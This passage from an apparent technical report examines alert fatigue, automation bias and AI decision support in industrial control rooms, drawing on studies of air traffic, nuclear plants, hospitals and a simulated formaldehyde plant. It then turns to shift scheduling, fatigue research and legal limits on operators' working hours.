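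The West African controllers worked under less favourable conditions, with fewer than 1% of alerts true. Still, 19 of the 26 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and no incident resulted from the false or missed alerts. Diack and colleagues suggest that the controllers relied on other, more accurate alerts that warned them earlier. But 19 also said that false alerts increased their workload, and ten said that false alerts reduced their situation awareness. False alerts can therefore make operators' work harder even when no accidents occur. Here the remedy was to stop the software from treating one aircraft as two.

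An operator who receives an early warning about a pump bearing is often in a weaker position than an American air traffic controller. She may not have been watching that bearing, most of the warnings are false, and she may have to send someone across the site to check. The air traffic results are therefore reassuring mainly for warnings that operators can check from their desks within seconds.

### Evidence from nuclear plants and the Washington Metro

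Nuclear operators describe both overload and distrust. For *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 operators from two Chinese nuclear sites for 30 to 40 minutes each. The operators had an average of 12.4 years' experience. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the sources of stress under seven headings: complex tasks, emergencies, shift work and sustained workload, alarms, screen layouts, dealing with errors, and communication.

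Of the 211 passages Wang and colleagues coded, 29 were about alarms. Of these, 24 concerned the number or frequency of alarms, and five concerned nuisance alarms, which the researchers connect with lower trust. This suggests that overload troubled the operators more than false alarms did, though these counts show how often a subject came up, not how much harm it did. The study did not measure how the operators responded to alarms, so it can't show that stress led to missed ones. It also did not cover early warnings from AI.

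The Washington Metro collision shows what can happen when a serious fault appears among routine alarms. On 22 June 2009, a train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. A track circuit, which detects trains electrically, had failed to register the stopped train, so the automatic controls let the train behind it keep moving. The circuit had been faulty since a crew replaced a component five days earlier.

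The NTSB found that track-circuit alarms were routine in the Metro's control centre, which received thousands each week. Even 5,000 a week would mean one every two minutes, day and night. Controllers could not have treated each one as an emergency, and most did not signal a train at risk. Overload, distrust and dulled attention may all have contributed, but one accident doesn't provide enough evidence to separate their effects.

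Nothing made the dangerous alarm stand out from the routine ones, so having better-rested or more attentive controllers would not have been enough. The NTSB recommended that the Metro analyse track data in real time to detect when a train disappeared from the system, and automatically alert staff to stop or slow trains. This would turn a vague equipment alarm into a specific warning with a clear response. The investigation also found that the Metro's engineers had developed a test for this kind of fault after near-collisions in 2005, but the Metro had not made it part of regular maintenance.

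### What hospitals and security teams add

Researchers have studied alert fatigue more in hospitals than in control rooms, but the hospital results need careful reading. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, tested 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward, where they had other tasks besides the alarms, such as calling the pharmacy. Half heard 18 alarms at the monitor's default settings, and the other half heard 11 because the researchers had adjusted the monitor to the patient's condition.

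With fewer alarms, the share that staff answered rose from 68.9% to 86.7%. Their average workload rating fell from 57.6 to 52.4, and the share of answered alarms that they handled wrongly fell from 9.5% to 2.6%. The higher response rate looks like relief from overload, but it could have another explanation. Both groups received the same eight alarms that required action, while the number that didn't fell from ten to three. Suppose staff in both groups answered all eight important alarms and 44% of the rest. The response rates would then be

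(8 + 0.44 × 10) / 18 ≈ 69% and (8 + 0.44 × 3) / 11 ≈ 85%

So almost all of the increase in the response rate could come from removing unimportant alarms, without any change in how people responded to the important ones. The fall in errors and workload is stronger evidence that the new settings helped. A utility that cuts its alarm list should expect its response rate to rise in the same way, and should separately track responses to the alarms it kept.

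Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of overload from those of attention dulled by repeated exposure. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. If exposure alone had dulled their attention, their response to newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it did not. These findings support removing repeats and limiting how many warnings arrive together, but give less support to the idea that people inevitably stop noticing a useful warning after a few months.

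Operators may call an alarm false even when the detector worked as designed. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 about the alarms they get when monitoring computer networks for attacks. The practitioners said that many alarms they called false were responses to unusual but legitimate activity. The detector had picked up the activity but had no information about the reason for it. A model that monitors pumps can raise the same kind of alarm when a maintenance crew runs a pump unusually hard during a test. The company could give the model the maintenance schedule, so that it can mark or hold back warnings from pumps under test, instead of raising the alarm threshold.

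The response rates from these workplaces do not apply to control rooms. Nurses can often examine the patient when a monitor sounds, while a grid operator may be 200 kilometres from the equipment. Security analysts' main job is handling alerts, some of which can wait in a queue, but an operator has to respond to warnings while running the plant. Attackers may also deliberately create alarms to distract security teams, whereas equipment faults such as a worn bearing involve no intent to distract.

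### How much is known about AI early warnings

There is almost no direct evidence on alert fatigue from AI early warnings in control rooms. None of the studies described here followed operators receiving warnings from a learned model over months of normal shifts. The nearest evidence comes from studies of students using simple aids and controllers using conventional conflict alerts, and from nuclear operators' accounts of ordinary alarms.

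Operators also take longer to find out whether an early warning was true than they do with any of these. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after every 30-second trial to show whether the student had answered correctly. A utility may inspect a bearing two weeks after the warning, and the operator who reported it may never hear the result. If she doesn't learn which warnings were right, she could come to distrust a good model or keep trusting a bad one.

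Chance can also mislead an operator at the start. When 12% of warnings are true, an operator who checks her first ten has a 28% chance of finding no fault. A company should tell operators before launch how many false warnings to expect, and tell whoever handled each warning what the inspection found. It should also record response rates from the first day, separately for each model and for warnings that prove true. Otherwise it will have no baseline if someone later suspects that operators have stopped paying attention.

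## Presenting AI warnings and advice so that operators check them

Operators can also trust software too much. Schuler's combined results showed that people followed more alarms without checking them as precision rose, so a company that reduces false alarms may end up with operators who check too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or assuming that no warning means no problem, without checking other available information. An operator makes a commission error when she acts on bad advice, for example by shutting down a healthy pump because the software diagnosed a worn bearing. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem that the software also missed, such as a bearing that heats up without triggering a warning. Showing the evidence behind each warning can prevent commission errors but not omission errors, because those occur when there is no warning to check.

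### How attention moves away from the data

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both errors to attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. When software handles one of an operator's several tasks well, she looks at the raw data for that task less often and spends the time on tasks that still need her. After weeks without a problem, her choice seems right, so she looks even less. Parasuraman and Manzey call this complacency. A supervisor can easily overlook it because the operator performs well until the software fails.

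Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had demonstrated the effect in 1993. Their participants did two simulated flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine readings and corrected faults. Participants noticed about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when its reliability varied. People whose only task was to watch the engine noticed most of the faults. Complacency therefore seems to require competing work, which control-room operators usually have.

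Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, argued that checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. An operator who inspected every pump that the model classifies as healthy would have no time for anything else. He considered an operator complacent only if she checked less often than the machine's reliability warranted. A company should therefore decide how often operators need to check before it blames them for checking too little.

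Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both errors in students who performed simulated flight tasks. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that needed action, while students with an aid responded to 59% of the events it did not report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them those instruments were reliable.

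In Manzey's experiments with simulated process control, some participants followed a false diagnosis even after opening the readings that disproved it. An alarm log that records whether the operator opened the trend is therefore useful evidence that the operator checked the alarm, but not proof.

Experience only partly protects operators from wrong automated advice. When Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator, almost all shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

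Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but two experiments suggest that training can reduce it somewhat. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and pairs of people did no better than individuals. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant readings than those who had only received a warning, though some still followed a false diagnosis. Companies should therefore let operators experience the software's mistakes in a simulator, and should not expect much from simply warning them about over-reliance.

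### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiments above used simple aids and mostly unrealistic tasks. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment closer to real control-room work. They divided 92 volunteers equally among four versions of the control desk for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The desk had three screens and 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant.

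| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. A few were doctoral students or professors. They had a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, always in the same order:

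- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. The participant has to switch to manual control and set the flow of nitrogen into the tank.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the tank pressure doesn't fall too far.
- A temperature control fails and sets off an alarm flood. The participant can't repair the fault from the desk, so she calls the supervisor, who sends a field operator, and has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

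The main part of the AI in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is a probability model built from the plant's physical equations. In the pressure scenario, the model detects that the automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is low, which suggests a failed control valve. It then predicts the results of different actions and selects the best one, in this case manual control with a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent narrows this range to a single value, 5.6. Because nobody can inspect the agent's reasoning, the software displays that value only if it falls inside the probability model's range. A box on the screen then shows the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps. The participant presses a button to accept the advice and carries out the steps herself.

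### Faster responses, but little change in workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who had the same screens without it. The times below are measured from the start of the fault and cover 21 people from each group. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

| Scenario and measure | Without AI | With AI | p | d |
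|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control: first action | 276 s (46) | 107 s (131) | < 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Pressure control: correct setting | 339 s (150) | 259 s (170) | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Nitrogen supply: first action | 267 s (80) | 63 s (84) | < 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Nitrogen supply: main response | 361 s (103) | 155 s (169) | < 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Alarm flood: first action | 190 s (117) | 117 s (56) | 0.14 | 0.8 |

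Three of the four effects in the two simpler scenarios are very large, but an early warning without recommended steps might have saved much of the same time. The AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to spot the change on a trend or wait for the alarm. The times with AI also varied widely, so the effect sizes are only approximate.

For the alarm flood, Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a "response time" of 788 seconds without AI and 680 with it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines this measure as how long the participant kept the plant under control. By that definition, the shorter time with AI is worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

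The 2025 analysis included 87 of the 92 participants. In the two simpler scenarios, people with the AI cleared the pressure alarm sooner and had fewer alarms than those with only on-screen procedures. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, the AI users' settings were also more accurate and the consequences were less serious. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The share of people who failed the task did not differ significantly in any scenario. But with 21 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 10%.

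Mietkiewicz and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the AI reduced workload. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 or 0.21, depending on the test), and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower with the AI (p = 0.04 or 0.02), which can easily occur by chance when seven scores are tested. Average heart rate was also lower, at the edge of significance, but the researchers did not correct for differences between individuals. They report the workload scores as bar charts and p-values, without exact effect sizes.

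### Whether situation awareness fell

Participants rated their own situation awareness after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A researcher also tested their awareness during the scenario by asking three questions and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The group with the AI did significantly worse on this test (p < 0.01).

However, the groups did not answer all the same questions. The researchers asked participants without AI which of two alarms they should verify first, and why, but asked participants with AI what the decision support system was about. A low score on the AI group's question may show only that someone had not read the suggestion box. The third question asked everyone what would change in the system after the action they had just taken, and the AI group scored significantly lower on it too. This is the best evidence in the experiment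 for a loss of awareness, though the person scoring the answers probably knew each participant's group.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from the same experiment. Participants with the AI looked more at its suggestion and less at the procedure, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. The abstract states that situation awareness increased, but the results show a decrease. Among participants with the AI, those who accepted its suggestions more often tended to have better awareness scores. Reading the advice may have helped them follow events, or people who understood the situation may have found the advice easier to accept.

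The experiment cannot show how often people would follow bad advice, because the researchers did not deliberately include any. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggested values as optimal for these scenarios. The closest case to an error was in the nitrogen-supply scenario, where the model first gave the control valve as the cause, then changed to the correct diagnosis after about ten seconds. A company that wants to know whether its operators check the software would have to repeat the experiment with working operators and some wrong diagnoses.

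### What people did with the advice

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Some skipped essential steps, and many forgot to press the button that accepted the advice. Many relied on the on-screen procedure instead of the AI, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they were running out of time.

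The AI's short list and the full procedure had much of the same content. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. A company can avoid this by having the software mark the relevant steps in the approved procedure instead of showing a second list beside it.

Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew more about the industry tended to use the on-screen procedures, while those with the least experience relied on the AI and paid little attention to the procedures. The comparison covers only a few people, but if the pattern holds more widely, the operators who rely most on the AI's advice are also the least able to recognise a mistake in it.

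Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators follow the full procedure when they have time and use AI advice when they don't. This is reasonable when tank pressure is falling, but less helpful in an alarm flood, where operators have the least time and the AI made the least measurable difference.

### Predicting a wrong response from the operator's behaviour

In the 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues also explored whether software could tell that an operator is about to fail. Eye trackers and sensor caps are impractical on a normal shift, so they used only what a control system can record: how quickly the participant acted, how many alarms she silenced or acknowledged, and how many displays and procedures she opened. They fitted two statistical models and found that some of these measures helped predict success or failure. For example, opening many displays when the task needs only one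 may mean that the participant is searching for the cause of the problem.

Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for a different model that used plant readings as well as the participant's actions. They want the software to suggest automatic control when it predicts that the operator won't cope. As with the pump model, accuracy alone means little if failures are rare. A company would need to know how many of the failures the model predicted, and how early.

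Both models were also trained on data from students facing three faults, and the 2025 models included the scenario and the group among their inputs. Their predictions may therefore partly reflect how difficult the alarm flood was. An experienced operator may also open many displays because she is checking thoroughly. For now, such a prediction is better used to prompt a colleague to offer help than to take control away from the operator.

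### Trends, confidence and reasons

The sensor trend is the most useful thing to show beside an early warning. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared ordinary alarms with graded ones that distinguished likely faults from possible ones, with participants who also had a second task. People did better at both tasks with graded alarms, and they detected faults best when they could also check the raw data. Checking worsened their performance on the second task when the alarms were ordinary, but not when they were graded, presumably because they knew which alarms most needed checking.

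The trend should include an independent measurement. If a temperature sensor has drifted, its trend will match the model's warning, because the model used the same sensor. For a pump bearing, the display could also show vibration and motor current. An invented warning might read: "Bearing 79 °C, expected 71 °C. Rising since Tuesday. Vibration normal. Of the last 50 warnings from this model, 6 found a fault." The operator can read that in a few seconds, and the normal vibration gives her a reason to suspect the sensor.

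The last sentence of that message states the model's confidence as a track record. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested confidence displays with 30 instructor pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew through icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where ice was forming. Those who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a wrong response. In a study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), volunteers predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Displaying the AI's confidence led them to follow it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Displaying confidence helps only if the stated figures match how often the model is right and the operator has something better to rely on when confidence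 is low.

Giving reasons for an AI's advice can make people less likely to spot its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

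Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a more favourable result when they gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, for example by drawing the proposed route. This suggests that an explanation on a control desk should let the operator verify the conclusion faster than she could work it out herself. She can check "Motor current is normal, so the pump is running" by looking at the current, but she has nothing to compare with a chart of how much each of 40 inputs contributed to the score.

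None of these studies of explanations used control-room operators, and most of the participants had little at stake. The studies show that explanations can increase misplaced trust, but not how often this would happen in a power plant.

### Asking first, ranking and recommending

Another way to make people think is to ask for their judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar measures with 199 people making decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Participants accepted less wrong advice than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked the measures less. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right, though their readings took no longer.

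A utility can therefore use this method where following bad advice is worse than rejecting good advice, and where staff have time to make their own assessment first. If a bearing has 16 days left before it reaches its alarm limit, the maintenance engineer can look at the trend and write down a likely cause before opening the model's diagnosis. An operator who has to respond to a falling tank pressure within minutes should see the diagnosis at once.

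Software can rank machines by how bad they look instead of labelling each one faulty or healthy. If an operator has an hour a day for 15-minute checks, the software can list the four pumps with the highest scores. Her workload is then the same every day, and she sees no labels that she might accept without thought. But the list looks equally urgent when all the pumps are healthy, and it would leave out a fifth faulty pump. The display should therefore also show each pump's score and how many unlisted pumps exceeded the warning threshold.

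The formaldehyde experiment offers some evidence on ranking alarms, because the first two groups differed only in whether colours showed each alarm's priority. The colours made little difference in the two simpler scenarios. In the alarm flood, significantly fewer people failed when they had the colours (p = 0.034), and they kept the plant under control for longer. This was also the one scenario where the AI did not help. The researchers tested many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

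Finally, the company has to choose whether the software only diagnoses the fault or also recommends an action, which is the third stage of automation described earlier. Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) compared the two in a simulator with 27 pilots who had to respond to ice on the aircraft. Accurate information from either kind of display helped pilots do better than they did with no aid, and inaccurate information made them do worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display of the aircraft's condition is preferable to one that recommends an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

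A diagnosis leaves the operator to decide what to do, which gives her a reason to look at the plant but also takes time. For an urgent and well-understood fault, such as the loss of a nitrogen supply, a recommended action is probably worth the risk if she can reverse it. For slow or unfamiliar faults, the software should give her the diagnosis and the evidence and let her choose the action.

### Language-model assistants

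Language models make checking harder because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Most of the evidence from control rooms so far is about what the software can do rather than how operators use it.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and connected to a laboratory test rig for small nuclear reactors. A program turns the sensor readings into sentences, and the model uses them to produce an assessment and suggested steps. In the reported examples, it repeated readings correctly, such as a control-rod position of 65.91%, and recommended moving the rod in steps of 5% with a 30-second pause after each. It also flagged inconsistent readings that the researchers fed it, such as a negative flow.

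These examples show that the model can read data accurately. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a faulty sensor, because a simple range check would also catch a negative flow. A sensor that reads 2 °C too high would be a harder test. The paper also claims that the assistant reduces cognitive load by putting complex states into plain language, but only a trial with operators could establish this. The stepwise advice is sensible, though, because the operator could compare the plant's response with the prediction after each step. Moving the rod from 66% to 80% this way would take about a minute and a half.

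*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) examines whether more capable models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, could manage process upsets that operators now handle by hand. It explains that engineers have mostly kept language models out of direct control because the models come with no proof that the plant will stabilize, no limit on how long they take to answer and no guarantee that they will keep the plant within its limits. The paper cites a recent assessment that process control is the least mature use of language models in process engineering. The assessment recommends having the model propose an action and a separate check validate it before it is carried out.

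The formaldehyde AI has a check of this kind, as it shows its learned agent's number only if the number falls within the physical model's range. PNNL's design also has one, which reruns the contingency analysis on each recommended action. These checks take little of the operator's time and work well for questions that a calculation can settle. They can't confirm that the model chose the right procedure, or that no crew is still standing beside the breaker the model recommends closing, so the operator has to check those points herself.

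Little has been published about how often these assistants are wrong in daily use, so a company has to measure this before it can decide how much checking it needs. In a hypothetical example, an operator asks 30 questions a shift, and finding each answer by hand takes five minutes. Reading the assistant's answer takes half a minute, and checking it against the cited document takes another two minutes.

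| | Time per shift | Wrong answers she may act on, at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand | 150 min | Depends on her own errors |
| Assistant, every answer checked | 75 min | Close to 0, if she catches every error |
| Assistant, no answers checked | 15 min | 1.2 |

Checking every answer takes an hour to find 1.2 errors. At the earlier price of $20 for 15 minutes, each error found costs about $67, so a check is worthwhile whenever acting on a wrong answer would cost more than that. A wrong telephone number costs less, but a wrong switching procedure could cost far more, so the company can require checks only for certain kinds of question.

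The operator may still stop checking. At a 4% error rate, she has a 66% chance of finding no errors in her first ten checks, and each check without an error makes the next one seem less necessary. The assistant can make checking easier by opening the source document at the exact passage, with the equipment name and the procedure's date visible.

Opening the sources behind a warning does not reveal conflicts the assistant missed. Suppose ten of 700 outage requests in a day contain a conflict and the assistant flags nine. The operator can confirm all nine without learning about the tenth. If someone also reads 50 of the other 691 requests at random, there is only about a 7% chance that the missed one is among them. It is more efficient to put requests with known conflicts into a test copy of the system and count how many the assistant flags. Staff can repeat the test whenever the supplier changes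 the model.

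## Staffing the shifts and handing over

Every check described so far needs an operator who is awake enough to make it. Operators are more likely to miss a wrong answer or a slowly warming bearing at four in the morning than at ten, and better monitoring software leaves them with less to keep them alert during the quiet hours.

### Why quiet nights are hard

The body clock lowers alertness at night even in people who have slept well, with a low point usually between about three and six in the morning. Bjerner, Holm and Swensson (1955) found the effect in the ledgers of a Swedish gasworks, where workers logged meter readings around the clock from 1912 to 1931. The ledgers contained about 75,000 errors, and the hourly count peaked at around three in the morning. The data are old, but they come from experienced staff whose work was much like keeping a control-room log.

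Time awake makes this worse. An operator who gets up at seven in the morning and starts her first 12-hour night shift at seven in the evening will have been awake for 24 hours when it ends, unless she naps beforehand. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid (1997) tested people on a hand-eye tracking task. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries. After 24 hours, the equivalent was about 0.10%.

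Even rested people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth (1948) studied it because British radar operators were missing submarines. He had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% by the end of two hours. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline.

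Judi See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies and found that people keeping watch become worse over time at telling signals from background, by an amount that depends on the task. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008) reviewed evidence that keeping watch is also tiring and stressful, even though the person appears to be doing nothing. A quiet shift therefore does not leave an operator fresh for an emergency at the end of it.

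Control rooms differ from these laboratory watches in ways that could make the decrement smaller or larger. Mackworth's signal was faint and disappeared at once, while an alarm sounds and stays on the screen. Operators can also talk to colleagues, look up trends and get out of their chairs. Peter Hancock (2013) even argued that experimenters create much of the decrement by forcing people to watch something dull that they did not choose. But the servicemen had 24 signals an hour for two hours, while an operator watches for 12 hours and may wait months for a serious fault that raises no alarm. The half-hour figure is a good reason to vary an operator's work and give her breaks, but it doesn't predict when she will miss something.

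### Shift length, rotation, breaks and naps

Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) combined studies of industrial accidents and injuries to estimate how the risk per hour of work changes with the schedule.

| Comparison | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Afternoon shift, compared with morning | +18% |
| Night shift, compared with morning | +30% |
| Second, third and fourth night in a row, compared with the first | +6%, +17%, +36% |
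| 12-hour shift, compared with 8-hour | +28% |

A newer meta-analysis by Dorothee Fischer and colleagues (2017) put the increase on night shifts at 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 60%. Both reviews mostly cover injuries to people doing physical work. A control-room error rarely injures the person who makes it, so the percentages may not apply to control rooms, though the effects probably run in the same direction.

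The figures allow a rough comparison of two ways for an operator to cover 24 hours of night work. Three 8-hour nights have an average relative risk of (1 + 1.06 + 1.17) / 3 ≈ 1.08. Two 12-hour nights have an average of (1 + 1.06) / 2 × 1.28 ≈ 1.32, if the effects of successive nights and shift length multiply. The longer shifts are then about 22% riskier per hour, but the operator has one fewer night to recover from, and staff often prefer them for the extra days off. They also reduce handovers at each desk from three a day to two.

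Roger Rosa and Michael Bonnet (1993) studied a natural gas utility that moved its staff from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. Ten months after the change, the staff still did worse on tests of alertness and performance than before, and they slept less during the working week, especially between night shifts.

Forward rotation, from mornings to afternoons to nights, suits most people better than backward rotation because the body clock adjusts more easily to a later bedtime than to an earlier one. Backward rotation can also leave very short breaks, such as finishing at eleven at night and starting again at seven. Mikael Sallinen and Göran Kecklund (2010) found that workers were more alert after changing from slow backward rotation to fast forward rotation. Because those workplaces changed direction and speed together, it is unclear which change helped. With two 12-hour shifts, direction matters less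 than limiting consecutive nights to two or three and allowing at least a full day before the switch back to days.

Breaks have clearer support. In a car plant where people worked two hours at a stretch, Tucker, Folkard and Ian Macdonald (2003) found about twice as many injuries in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. The benefit of naps is less certain. Christian Martin-Gill and colleagues (2018) combined trials of naps on shift and found that they moderately reduced sleepiness at the end of the shift (a standardised difference of 0.40), but improved reaction times by only 0.12, which could be due to chance. People are also groggy for up to half an hour after waking. Breaks and naps both require a second qualified person to take over the desk, so a company that staffs nights with one operator cannot provide either.

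### Legal limits on hours

The United States sets exact limits for nuclear operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Work hours*, as it stood in July 2026, gives these:

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours |
| Between work periods | 10-hour break, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Any 9 days | One break of at least 34 hours |
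| Operators on 12-hour shifts | An average of 2.5 days off a week |

A company can replace the last rule with an average of no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks. Both rules allow the same hours for full shifts, since 4.5 shifts of 12 hours make 54 hours. During the first 60 days of a plant outage, operators working on it need only three days off in every 15. A company needs a waiver to exceed the limits for an individual. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to assess that person face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins and to record its reasons.

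A schedule can meet these limits and still leave operators tired. Someone who gets up two hours before a 16-hour working day will have been awake for 18 hours by the end, past the point where Dawson and Reid's participants performed as if they had been drinking. The rule partly addresses this by also requiring companies to design schedules that prevent impairment from fatigue and to compare hours worked with performance every year.

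These limits may soon change. The NRC proposed a large revision of its security and fitness-for-duty rules in June 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury lists risk-based fatigue management among the changes. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that the agency aimed to finish its whole overhaul by 23 November. A company should check the current text before drawing up a schedule.

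The pipeline rules, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids, require each company to set its own maximum hours, allow enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and train operators and supervisors to recognise fatigue. An operator who works a 12-hour shift and sleeps for eight hours has four hours left in the day for travel, meals and everything else. The company must also have a handover procedure that specifies what information to exchange, record each handover, and review every operator's workload about once a year.

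The European Union's Working Time Directive requires 11 hours of rest a day and limits night work that involves heavy mental strain to eight hours in any 24. It allows exceptions for electricity, gas and water supply if workers get equivalent rest. A control room where night work counts as heavy mental strain therefore needs such an exception to run 12-hour night shifts.

### Fewer people watching more equipment

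Staffing one desk around the clock takes 14 twelve-hour shifts a week. If people average 42 hours a week but are away eight weeks a year for leave, illness and training, each covers about three shifts a week, so the desk needs five people. That is why companies hope AI monitoring will let them close desks at night or run several sites from a regional centre.

In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) describe the same trend in shipping, where one person on shore may soon look after several vessels. They note that these operators face both underload, because they mostly monitor, and overload, because each additional system adds data. Neither is visible in an operator's average workload over the shift.

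In an invented example, ten pumping sites each have an operator who receives one early warning per 12-hour shift and takes 15 minutes to check it. The company replaces the ten operators with one regional operator, who receives ten warnings a shift. Checking them takes two and a half hours, which seems light. She can check four warnings an hour, and if the warnings are independent, she will receive more than that in only about one hour in 600.

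Then a storm crosses the region and every site raises three warnings in the same hour. A local operator at each site would have needed 45 minutes to check them, but the regional operator has seven and a half hours of checks to do in that hour. If this happens once a month, her average rises only from 10 warnings a shift to 10.5.

The reason is that pooling sites smooths out only the warnings that have nothing to do with each other. If the number of warnings from each of n sites has a standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two sites is ρ, the total has a standard deviation of

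σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Heatwaves, voltage dips and lost data links raise warnings at many sites at once, as does a bad update to a monitoring model that all the sites use. With 100 sites and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard deviation of the total number of warnings is 3.3 times as large as it would be if the sites were independent. A company should replay its worst past events to count the warnings in the first hour, then decide who would help and how soon that person could be at a desk. Showing 30 warnings from one storm as a single event also helps, as long as the operator can still see a site whose warning has another cause.

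Some companies leave the night desk empty and have the software call someone at home. Lars Torsvall and Torbjörn Åkerstedt (1988) recorded the sleep of ship's engineers who were on call for alarms from an unattended engine room. On those nights the engineers slept for less time and less deeply, and some of the disturbance occurred before any alarm sounded. The study was small, but few others examine an arrangement so similar to this one.

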